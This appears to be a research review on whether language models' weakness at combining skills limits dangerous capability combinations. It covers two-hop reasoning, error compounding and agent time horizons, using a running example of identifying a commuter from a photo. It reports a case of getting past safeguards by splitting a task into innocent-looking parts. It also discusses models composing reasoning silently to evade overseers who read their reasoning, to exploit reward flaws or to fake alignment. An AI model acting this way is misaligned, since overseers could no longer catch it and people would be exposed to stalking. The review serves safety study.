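# Does weakness at combining skills limit how often harmless abilities of language models add up to dangerous ones?

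## What does it mean for harmless skills to add up to a hazard?

Large language models are programs that developers train on very large collections of text, mainly by having them predict the next word. Training gives them many abilities that nobody programmed in one by one, such as translating, writing code or, in models that also take images, describing a picture. Most of these abilities are harmless on their own, but some may be dangerous in combination. Researchers had raised this worry by 2021. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) had a heading for "emergent hazardous capabilities", dangerous abilities that appear as models grow and that designers may discover only after release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) added that nobody can try every wording of a request, so it is hard to rule out that a model can do a given task.

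However, language models have a well-known tendency to fail at combining things they can do separately. The question is whether this weakness protects anyone, and for how long.

Suppose a woman posts a photo of her coffee from a railway platform. A language model could use one skill, recognizing places, to identify the station from the tiling and the corner of a sign. It could use another, reading timetables, to work out from the clock in the background that the train behind her is the 7:42 towards the coast. It could then search the web and find her picture and name on the staff page of a company in a town on that line. A stranger using the model would now know who she is and where she will probably stand tomorrow morning. *Not Where You Think* (2026) describes models that reason in several steps and can search the web as powerful tools for extracting sensitive information from ordinary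 posts.

### Skills, and the number of ways to combine them

Here, a skill is an ability that a model has learned and that researchers can test on its own. Developers of AI agents also use the word for a file of instructions or tools that a user installs. We call such a file a skill package, and adding one doesn't require training the model. Our definition of a skill is imprecise, because it depends on what counts as an ability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a "capability". In practice, they credit a model with one when it does well on tasks that supposedly need it.

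Papers on composition make the idea of a skill precise by narrowing it. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, work with simple functions on short strings of symbols and say a model has a capability if it computes the function accurately on random inputs. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, define competence at a skill as the model's success rate, from 0 to 1, on questions about texts that call for the skill. The success rate suits the platform photo better, because a model that recognizes a third of all stations has the skill to that degree.

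Whether the skills being combined count as harmless also depends on how finely we divide tasks into skills. We counted working out where a photo was taken as one skill above, but Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, describe it as combining visual clues with knowledge of the world, and they built a tool that splits the task into those two stages. This difference causes little trouble as long as the division stays fixed within a comparison, but it can change which skills count as harmless. If the division is coarse enough, "finding strangers from their photos" is a single harmful skill.

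Composition means using two or more skills or facts together to do something that none of them does alone. A skill set of size k is a group of k skills that one task requires together; the platform photo needs a set of size three. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* that N skills give C(N, k) sets of size k, which grows roughly as the k-th power of N. Their list of 101 language skills gives 5,050 pairs, 166,650 triples and about 79 million sets of five.

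No training collection covers all of that, so compositional generalization matters, which means succeeding on combinations that did not occur in training when their parts did. Ramesh and colleagues define it formally: given a list of functions F₁ to F_L and an input x, a model generalizes if its output equals F_L(…F₂(F₁(x))…) for any choice of functions. One of their designs has 21 basic functions and room for five in a row. This allows 3,125 compositions if each function may appear only in its usual position, and about 4 million if functions may appear anywhere. Ramesh and colleagues call such growth an "explosion of capabilities". The definition is harder to apply to real models because outsiders seldom know what the training data contained. The data surely included station photos and timetables, but it may or may not have included a worked example of using them together to trace a commuter.

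### When a combination is hazardous

A hazardous combination is a set of skills that are each harmless alone but together enable serious harm. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the most explicit formal version. It starts with a set of capabilities and a list of rules, each of the form "these capabilities together produce that one". Whenever the set contains all of a rule's ingredients, the rule adds its product to the set, and this repeats until nothing new appears. The system is safe if the final set contains no forbidden items. Spera's central theorem is that two safe systems can combine into an unsafe one. The proof needs only two capabilities u₁ and u₂, a forbidden item f, and one rule by which u₁ and u₂ together produce f. A system with only u₁ or only u₂ cannot produce f, but a system with both can.

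The framework also defines a minimal unsafe set, which becomes safe if any single member is removed. The platform trio may not be minimal, since a name and a station without the hour might be enough for a patient stalker.

Spera concedes that the underlying observation is not new, and that security researchers have studied harmful combinations of permissions for decades. The theorem is simple enough to check by hand. Spera also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs of tool-using software contained joint dependencies of this kind. That figure is more open to doubt, because it comes from a preprint by a single author at a company that has filed a provisional patent on the method, and it rests partly on an automatic labelling rule. The assumption that matters most here is that a rule fires whenever its ingredients are present. A language model may recognize the station, read the timetable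 and search competently, and still never combine the three. Spera lists rules that fire only with some probability among the open problems, and the whole dispute about language models concerns rules of that kind.

Mathematics cannot settle what belongs on the forbidden list. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, Carter Musheno argues that an impressive skill becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The danger therefore depends on who uses the model and what that person already has. A private detective could always have found the woman on the platform. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues make this point in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) about their own experiments in putting names to anonymous profiles. A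 skilled investigator would recognize the same clues their models used, but the models reduced the cost to between one and four dollars a profile.

A model's weakness at combining skills offers less protection when a person plans the steps and carries results from one to the next, because part of the combining then happens outside the model. Lermen and colleagues describe earlier work in which Li tried to identify scientists from partly redacted interviews and got around a model's safeguards by breaking the job into innocent-looking tasks. Li recovered 6 identities from 24 interviews. Lermen and colleagues then gave the whole job to a model with web search and judged that it identified 9 of 33 scientists.

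### Silent and written-out, at once and in sequence

A model can combine facts or skills in writing or in its internal computation. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the question of who is married to the performer of the song "Imagine". In written-out composition, commonly called chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes that the performer is John Lennon and that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. In silent composition, which papers also call latent reasoning, the model must answer "Yoko Ono" at once and make the link through Lennon internally. For the platform photo, the written-out version would name the station, then the train, then the search terms, and a person or a second program could read along. The silent version would go straight from the picture to the name.

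The distinction matters for safety as well as performance. Balesni and colleagues argue that if a model could not combine even two facts without writing out its reasoning, that would be evidence that it would also have to write out the much longer reasoning behind serious harm, where overseers could catch it. But they warn against relying on this argument. Their results were mixed and changed with the experimental set-up.

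Tasks also differ in how they combine skills. Some require several skills in one output. In the Skill-Mix test, which Zhao and colleagues use, a model receives a topic and k skills drawn at random from a list, and must write a short, coherent text that shows all of them. For k above one, the text can have at most k − 1 sentences, so the model cannot give each skill its own sentence. Other tasks are chains, in which the output of one step is the input of the next. Examples are the nested functions of Ramesh and colleagues and the multi-digit multiplication that Dziri and colleagues used to test the limits of composition.

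The platform case is mostly a chain. The model cannot pick the timetable until it has identified the station, and a wrong station ruins every later step. But identifying the station means weighing the tiles, the signs and the look of the train together, which is closer to doing several things at once. Real hazards will usually mix steps done in sequence with steps done together, and good results on one kind are, by themselves, weak evidence about the other.

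### Three meanings of "how often"

To ask how often harmless skills add up to dangerous ones is to ask at least three things.

- How many hazardous combinations are within reach? This is a count of skill sets.
- What share of attempts at a given combination succeeds? This is a rate for one task and one model.
- How frequently does the hazard arise in actual use? This depends on people as well as on models.

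The number of dangerous combinations is the least known quantity. A model that managed only a tenth of the three-skill combinations from a set of 101 skills could still manage more than 16,000, but nobody has established what fraction of such combinations could do harm. Whether a combination is achievable also depends on the particular model, its tools, the number of attempts and the minimum success rate chosen.

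Luo and colleagues measured the share of attempts that succeed on a task close to the example. They took 500 photos in California, many of them staged selfies and views of homes, and asked 13 models where each one was. The reasoning models came within 1,850 feet, the radius that California's privacy law treats as precise location, in 11.6% of cases on average, about twice the rate of people without special training. The task was therefore within reach of these 2025 models at a bar of 10%, but not at 50%. With three guesses the average rose to 15.0%. Three independent guesses would have raised it to roughly 30%, so the extra guesses largely repeated the mistakes of the first. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker less than they would if they were independent, at least when they use the same model and the same picture.

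Systems can do better than that on the full task of identifying a person. Lermen and colleagues' system correctly named 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, wrongly named 25, and mostly declined to guess for the rest. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, though the researchers removed the direct identifiers before the test. Lermen and colleagues expect people who try to stay hidden to be harder to identify.

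Frequency in use can be high even when the share of successes is tiny. If one request in a million produces a certain harmful result, a test of a thousand requests will almost certainly miss it, but a billion requests will produce it about a thousand times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query produces a given behavior. They found that the largest such probability in a sample rises predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast risks for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. Frequency can also stay low when the share is high, if few people want the result or the provider blocks those who do. Weak composition directly affects the count and the success rate, but its effect on frequency depends on how many people try and how persistent they are.

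### Three positions on the weakness

Somebody who grants that models combine skills poorly can still hold very different views of what follows.

One view is that weakness at combining skills shrinks the set of dangerous combinations. Ramesh and colleagues state the strongest form of this view, that if a model does not learn to compose its capabilities, testing them separately is enough to characterize it. An evaluator could then check place recognition, timetables and web search one at a time, without testing them together. Real models do compose to some extent, so the view has to be weakened to say that models mostly can't combine large sets of skills, and that the evaluator can therefore concentrate on small ones.

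Another view is that the weakness only postpones the danger. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* discusses whether the limits on models' reasoning are fundamental or will go away with larger models and better training, but doesn't settle the question. The survey also describes why a delay could end abruptly. Suppose a task needs three skills, fails if any one of them fails, and the failures are independent. With each skill at 50%, the task succeeds 12.5% of the time; with each at 90%, it succeeds 73% of the time. Steady progress on each skill then looks like a sudden jump in performance on the task. Forecasting the jump would require a correct list of the skills, which researchers are unlikely to have for many of the capabilities that matter, according to the survey.

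Or the weakness may itself do harm. A model that identifies the right station but the wrong train may name a different woman, and the stranger may turn up at her office instead. The 25 wrong names in the Hacker News experiment are the kind of error that could harm a bystander. More generally, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* warns that models which cannot reason robustly in unfamiliar situations may behave unsafely. This view is compatible with either of the others.

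There is little direct evidence for any of the three. The papers on composition seldom discuss hazards. Arora and Goyal, whose theory concerns how combined skills emerge as models grow, mention AI safety briefly in their introduction, and Zhao and colleagues mention it in one sentence of their abstract. Their tests involve rhetorical devices and reading comprehension. Applying their results to the woman on the platform, or to anything worse, requires assuming that dangerous combinations behave like harmless ones of the same size, which these papers do not test.

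No author seems to have argued the whole question either. The 2024 survey comes closest. It says that both the strengths and the limits of models' reasoning create risks, but it offers this as a reason for research and draws no conclusion. Spera argues that harmless parts can make a harmful whole, but assumes that models have no weakness at combining them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans connect the weakness to safety, but only for silent composition. The three positions are therefore mostly inferences from work done for other reasons.

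## Can models combine facts they know without writing out the steps?

The smallest test of composition uses two facts, as in the question "When was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?" The first fact, or first hop, links the book to John Boyne, and the second links Boyne to 1971. Boyne is the bridge entity, which joins the two facts. The question doesn't name him, so the model must either name him before giving the year (written-out composition) or get from the book to 1971 internally (silent composition).

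Models often fail to combine two facts without writing out the steps, even when they know both. In 2022 Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap and measured it in the GPT-3 family with questions about celebrities and encyclopedia facts. Each example needs three questions. The first might ask who wrote a certain book, the second might name the writer and ask when he was born, and the third would then ask when the book's author was born, without naming him. The gap is the share of examples where the model gets the third question wrong, counting only those where it gets the first two right. If a model knows both facts in 60 of 100 examples and answers the combined question correctly in 24 of those 60, it gets 36 wrong, so its gap is 36/60, or 60%.

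### How large the gap is

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the measurement on newer models and more kinds of task. They write a task as g(f(x)), where f might map a book to its author and g might map an author to a birth year. Their 18 tasks also include translating a word's antonym into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt gives ten solved examples in a bare question-and-answer format before the question, and only an exact match counts as correct. Depending on the task, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) failed on 20% to 100% of the examples for which it answered each hop correctly on its own.

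For a comparison across models they used four of the tasks, with 100 examples each.

| Comparison by Khandelwal and Pavlick | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

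Increasing model size narrowed the gap less and less, and the gap did not shrink at all between the Llama 3 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering, so the last two rows compare combining facts silently with combining them in writing. Khandelwal and Pavlick are cautious about the large drop for o4-mini because OpenAI does not disclose how the model works.

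All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones seem to do better. In informal tests that allowed no written steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered many two-hop questions and some three-hop ones, but almost no four-hop ones. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026, does clearly better on such questions than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests didn't use Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, so their results can't be added to the Llama 3 curve. They do suggest that the curve's flat stretch is specific to that model family rather than a general limit.

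A right answer doesn't prove that the model combined separate facts, though. Khandelwal and Pavlick studied the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the logit lens, a technique that shows which word each layer's internal state is closest to producing. When the model translated an antonym into Spanish, the English antonym usually appeared first. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared, even though the year was right. The model may have computed the year directly from the film, or it may have read both on the same web page during training and learned them as a single fact.

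### Facts that never appeared together

To exclude such shortcuts, Balesni and colleagues taught models facts about invented people. They made up 693 chains of facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data included each individual fact in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, it also included the combined question (where was Russ's spouse born?), answered both with and without written steps, so the models had plenty of practice at combining facts without writing out the steps. The other 243 chains served as the test. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, learned the individual facts and did well on the test when they wrote out the steps, but scored no better than chance when they didn't.

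Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this in two ways, and neither worked. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through layers in a fixed order, so it can't use a second fact that sits in a lower layer than the first. The researchers forced the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, but accuracy stayed near chance. Bad ordering could not have been the whole explanation anyway, because facts scattered at random would fall in the right order about half the time. The researchers also tried rewarding the model during training for representing the bridge entity partway through, but this did no better.

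Llama 3 8B could at least sometimes combine the invented facts without writing out the steps when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also combine a new fact with one it already knew. Balesni and colleagues tested this with 17 further datasets of about 20 facts each, in which invented people had real attributes. For example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, and the model might already know who created Scala. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the questions that required combining them. Dividing 20 by 65 suggests that it succeeded in a little under a third of the cases where it knew both facts. Nadia appears nowhere in the original training data, so no shortcut explains these answers, and a model of this size does have some ability to combine facts silently,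 though a weak one.

### Why the second hop fails

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from how the model represents the bridge entity, in this case Hay. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To answer the combined question, it has to use Hay as the input to another lookup, and the representation it learned for output may not work for that.

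Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found something close to this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up symbols, so they controlled all of its training data. The data stated every fact on its own, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop examples, which combine two facts. After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions whenever the second fact had appeared in two-hop examples, even if the first had not. It kept failing when the second fact had only appeared alone.

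The failures came from where the model looks up each fact. When a question needs only one fact, the answer has formed by layer five, and the layers above only convert it into output. When a question needs two, layer five holds only the bridge, and the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They had never learned to do that for facts that appeared only alone in training. Zhang and colleagues then made the model run its input through the same set of layers twice, so that the second lookup could reuse what the model had learned for the first. This version succeeded on every type of combination.

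Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reached a related conclusion about ordinary pretrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Shi changed single facts by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. For example, a model might learn that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and then have to name the head of state of her country. The models could state the new facts 97–100% of the time but correctly answered only about 30% of 213 questions that required combining facts. They had answered 51–54% correctly when the same questions relied on the original facts.

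Shi found that the second lookup starts using the bridge in the middle layers, whereas fine-tuning mostly changes what the model produces near the end. In the middle layers, the model's representation of the bridge still resembled the old country. When Shi replaced it with the model's own representation of the new entity and changed nothing else, accuracy in one model rose from at most 28% to about 55%. A training method that stores facts in this form from the start reached 62–71%. Shi's paper is a single-author preprint, but it gives good reason to think that experiments with fine-tuned facts understate what models can do with facts from pretraining. Even with facts from pretraining, the models Shi tested failed on nearly half the chains.

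### What training has to supply

Learning both facts in pretraining isn't enough either. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on biographies, in ordinary English, of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of questions that combined two, such as when somebody's friend was born.

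Karmim and colleagues then added training text that combined facts about some of the people, in nine formats. With the best format, accuracy on questions left out of fine-tuning reached 76% for these people, but it never rose above 2% for anyone else. Text that wrote out the intermediate step, naming the friend along with the friend's birthday, did not by itself improve silent composition in these small models, while text that left out the friend's name helped a great deal.

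Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can reason silently only about people who appeared in combined contexts in its pretraining data. If that held for large models and for other kinds of fact, it would support the view that weak composition keeps the set of dangerous combinations small, at least when models don't write out the steps. But Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got around the restriction in another eight-layer model, trained on symbols, by changing only the layout of the training data. They showed the model each single fact both in the usual way and after a meaningless placeholder, which moved the fact to the position where a second hop would be.

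With that change, the model learned to combine facts it had never seen combined, eventually without error. It still needed two-hop examples involving other facts, and it had to see both groups of facts in the new layout. Karmim and colleagues' nine formats altered only the text about the people they had chosen for exposure, which may be why nothing carried over to the others. Venuto and Venuto take their result as evidence that the gap is not a fundamental limit of the architecture. But their main experiments used 200 symbols, and they don't claim that the same trick would work on natural language.

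Training after pretraining also affects how well models combine facts. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, object that the usual measure treats a fact as known after one right answer, which may be luck. They counted a failure to combine only if the model had answered correctly in several wordings and got each sub-question right on its own. Three models knew individual facts about equally well (88–90%), but their failure rates were 0%, 12% and 47% when they had to put two events in order. The best model had been trained by reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check, and the worst by imitating written reasoning.

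Those rates come from only 17, 25 and 19 questions, so the 47% amounts to nine mistakes. The models also had different starting points before this training. Putting two dates in order means comparing two facts, which isn't quite the same as using one fact to find the next. The effect of written steps is clearer. When Yu and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning, 70–75% of the failures disappeared.

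A model may fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt and it doesn't have to recall them. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens each and tested them on a tiny puzzle. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, matches each of three other people to one of them born in the same year, and ends with a question. The best models, transformers with 8 billion parameters, scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of that improvement over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

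Allen-Zhu tested base models, which have had no training after pretraining. The Llama 3 model that Balesni and colleagues found could combine facts from the prompt had been trained further, which may account for some of the difference in results. Allen-Zhu advises putting simple two-hop examples into pretraining early, because the skill can be hard to add later.

### What mathematics says about the architecture

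These experiments show what particular models learned, and a better-trained transformer might do more. A proof could settle whether some limit will remain however well developers train. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, have one for a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. Their prompt lists n facts of one kind (the mother of John is Helen, and so on), then n facts of another kind (Helen is a doctor, and so on), and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. Suppose the layer has H attention heads, which work in parallel, and each head passes on d numbers with a precision of p bits. The layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

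n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

Peng and colleagues make the argument by counting bits. They imagine three people. Grace knows everyone's mother, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other, because all the words in a layer pass on their information at once. Grace can tell Xavier that the mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that he will need Helen's profession, so she has to send her whole list. A list that gives each of n women one of n professions takes n log₂ n bits, which is more than the layer can carry. Each of the H heads reduces everything on Faye's side to a weighted sum of d numbers and one number for the total weight, so with p bits per number the layer carries only H(d + 1)p bits.

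A layer with 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16-bit precision can carry 12,480 bits, and a list of more than about 1,200 women needs more than that. The theorem also shows that the chance of a wrong answer is at least R/(3n log₂ n), where R is the number of missing bits and n is the number of women. This lower bound is 14% for 2,000 women and stays below one third however long the list gets.

Real models have dozens of layers, and a later layer can in principle use an earlier one's output. Peng and colleagues only suspect that the weakness carries over to these models. In a separate result that assumes a conjecture about how much memory certain problems require, they show that transformers with any number of layers cannot carry out several elementary computations needed to multiply long numbers and solve logic puzzles, once the problems are large enough. Most complexity theorists believe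 the conjecture, but like the better-known P ≠ NP, it is unproven. Neither result rules out that a full-size model could answer two-hop questions of ordinary size.

Both results concern answers that a model gives without writing anything first. If it first writes that John's mother is Helen, then "Helen" becomes part of its input and the remaining question has only one hop. In the story of the three people, Xavier can now tell Faye whom he is asking about, and she needs to send only one profession. Writing the step out also avoids the difficulty that Balesni and colleagues suspect, because the model reads the bridge as an ordinary word. Peng and colleagues accept that a short written step can plausibly avoid their limit for one composition, but they prove that a single layer needs far more written text when many compositions follow one another. A model also has more chances to make an error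 in a long chain.

### Which hazards need silent composition

The stranger with the platform photo doesn't need the model to combine facts without writing out the steps. He is happy for it to write down every step, and he can check each one. Most people who deliberately misuse a model are in the same position, because they want the result and have no reason to forbid visible steps. They will use a reasoning model, which has a smaller gap, so we can learn little about them from the gap in models that answer at once.

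Silent composition matters more in systems that return only a short answer. For example, a model that screens job applications and outputs only a score could infer an applicant's age from her school and graduation year and lower her score because of it, even if nobody intended this. An auditor would have no written reasoning to check.

This ability matters most where overseers read a model's reasoning to catch dangerous plans, because the model would have to do the incriminating part of its thinking without writing it out to get past them. Balesni and colleagues give two examples of reasoning that would concern overseers: a model looking for flaws in its training reward so that it can exploit them, and a model working out how its developers test it so that it can pretend to share their aims.

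A poor score on Russ and Hay is weak evidence that a model could not do this. Balesni and colleagues point out that the relevant facts might already be in the prompt or be prominent in what the model knows, unlike two pieces of trivia from separate documents. In their own experiments, models combined facts from the prompt more easily. They suggest testing for the danger directly by having models attempt harmful tasks while another model reads their reasoning and tries to catch them.

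## Do errors multiply along a chain of steps?

A model that writes out its steps doesn't have to combine facts silently, but each written step is another chance to make a mistake. Tracing the woman on the platform takes only three or four steps. Breaking into a company's network may take dozens, and a model that gets almost every step right could still fail nearly every time. Even a model with all the necessary skills would then rarely complete long dangerous tasks.

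Whether errors multiply depends on what happens after a mistake. If one mistake ruins every later step, a long chain is very unlikely to succeed. If the model or its user can notice the mistake and try again, the length of the chain matters far less.

### Long calculations in 2023

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected the best-known evidence that errors ruin long chains. They chose three tasks that anyone can solve by following a fixed procedure. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was a logic puzzle that involves working out from clues who lives in which house and who owns which pet. The third was picking the numbers with the highest sum from a list of whole numbers, without picking any two that are next to each other.

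They described every problem as a computation graph, a diagram in which points are values and arrows show which values are used to compute others. For 7 × 49, the graph has a point for 7 × 9 = 63, which leads to a written 3 and a carried 6. Another point holds 7 × 4 = 28, which becomes 34 when the solver adds the carried 6. Putting the 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. The graph shows how many steps in a row depend on one another and how many values the solver has to keep track of at once. It also lets researchers find exactly where a model went wrong.

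GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right with no solved examples in the prompt, and ChatGPT got 55%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew, and adding solved examples did not change the trend. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but failed on larger ones. The same thing happened when the training data included every intermediate step. The researchers also tried training long after accuracy had stopped improving, in case the general procedure emerged late, but one such run, which cost $50,000, didn't help.

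They argue that GPT-3 had not learned the procedure but matched parts of a new problem to calculations from its training data, which they call subgraph matching. The calculations leading to its correct answers had appeared in training much more often than those leading to its wrong ones. On four-digit by two-digit problems, which were outside the training data, 82.3% of the model's correct answers had at least one mistake in the steps.

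Dziri and colleagues also separated fresh mistakes, where a model has the right inputs but computes the wrong result, from inherited ones, where it calculates correctly from a value that was already wrong. Inherited mistakes were usually more common, so the models could often do the individual steps and still get the final answer wrong.

No one seems to have published a repeat of these tests on models from 2025 or 2026. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, still describe multiplying large numbers as notoriously difficult for transformers. The closest evidence on newer models uses simpler arithmetic. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigns common words numbers between −99 and 99, then a list of words whose numbers they had to add up. Each word required one lookup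 and one addition. In a single answer, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent and one error spoils the sum, GPT-5 made roughly one error per 10,000 words.

Addition is easier than multiplication, and Sinha and colleagues point out that a model could in theory compute parts of a sum in parallel, which makes addition a weaker test of long chains. Still, a model that reliably completes two thousand small steps is far more capable than the models of 2023.

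Scores on harder mathematics have also risen. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theoretical limits, cited low scores on FrontierMath as a sign that exact reasoning is intrinsically difficult for these models. The best score on the benchmark's hardest tier was then 29.2%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier. The survey also describes a theoretical result that makes such progress less surprising. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate any logical circuit of T elementary operations if it may write T intermediate steps. The architecture therefore allows long calculations, as long as the model writes them out and gets each step right.

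### The arithmetic of small errors

Dziri and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why accuracy should collapse as problems grow. Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, the per-step error rate. Suppose also that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is then

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Setting this equal to one half gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

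n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε)

If errors are independent, a model with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 0.1%, the figure is about 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues emphasize that the manageable length grows tenfold when single-step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, even though someone who follows only that accuracy may think progress has nearly stopped.

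The formula assumes that nobody ever recovers from a mistake. Dziri and colleagues relax this in a second proof, about tasks that apply the same operation over and over. Let sₙ be the chance that the model's current value is right after n steps, and let c be the chance that a step takes it from a wrong value back to the right one. There are two ways to be right after step n. The model was right before and made no mistake, or it was wrong before and recovered:

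sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

In the proof, c is the highest possible chance of recovery, so the formula gives an upper bound on success. As the chain gets longer, this bound settles at

c / (c + ε)

At that level, the number of runs that go wrong at each step exactly equals the number that recover. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.05, the limit is 0.83. A model that never recovers completes 100 such steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. A model that recovers from one wrong state in twenty at each step is right about 83% of the time after either 100 or 1,000 steps.

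Dziri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that long chains fail almost surely, because they assume that c is much smaller than ε. The assumption is reasonable for the tasks they studied. In 7 × 49, a model that carries a 5 instead of the 6 will add it correctly to 28, get 33, and answer 333. Only another mistake of exactly the right size would produce 343. In their proof, a model can recover only by this kind of luck, because it applies the next step to whatever value it has and never checks earlier steps.

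The assumption fails when a wrong value causes a noticeable problem. If the model places the woman at a station where no train leaves at 7:42, it can notice the mistake from the timetable and look at the photo again. A crash can likewise alert a program's author to a mistake. Recovery is also easier in tasks with many acceptable routes, because a model that strays from one may be able to continue on another. Dziri and colleagues extended their proof to such tasks, and the limit is the same, but there is much less reason to expect c to be tiny in these tasks.

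Models do not reliably find their mistakes without that kind of evidence. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that asking a model to correct its own reasoning does not reliably improve that reasoning without feedback from outside the model. The value of c therefore depends partly on the task. For the same model, it can be close to zero in mental arithmetic and high in programming.

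### Do real agents fail at a constant rate?

Most work doesn't divide into equal steps, so researchers measure a task's length in time. METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task and records how often an AI agent completes it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. A 50% horizon of one hour means the agent completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the agent may need more or less time.

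In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that the simple formula describes these results too. In this version, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, so its 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. High reliability is possible only on short tasks, since an agent succeeds 80% of the time at tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% of the time at tasks about a seventieth as long.

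METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People didn't fit the model as well. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at twelve hours. A constant failure rate would have left them with 0.4% by then. (Ord gives 6.25%, but this comes from halving the success rate each time the length doubles, whereas his model requires squaring it.)

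In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for AI agents as well. "Hazard rate" is the usual term in survival analysis for the failure rate, the chance of failing at the next moment given success so far. Ord changed his mind because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

success = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

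Here t is the length of the task, λ is a scale parameter that stretches the curve to longer or shorter tasks, and κ sets its shape. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is the half-life model. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has not failed in the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found values of κ below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people.

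The shape makes a large difference. For a 50% horizon of one hour, the formula gives these results:

| | Constant rate (κ = 1) | Typical AI agent (κ = 0.6) | People (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
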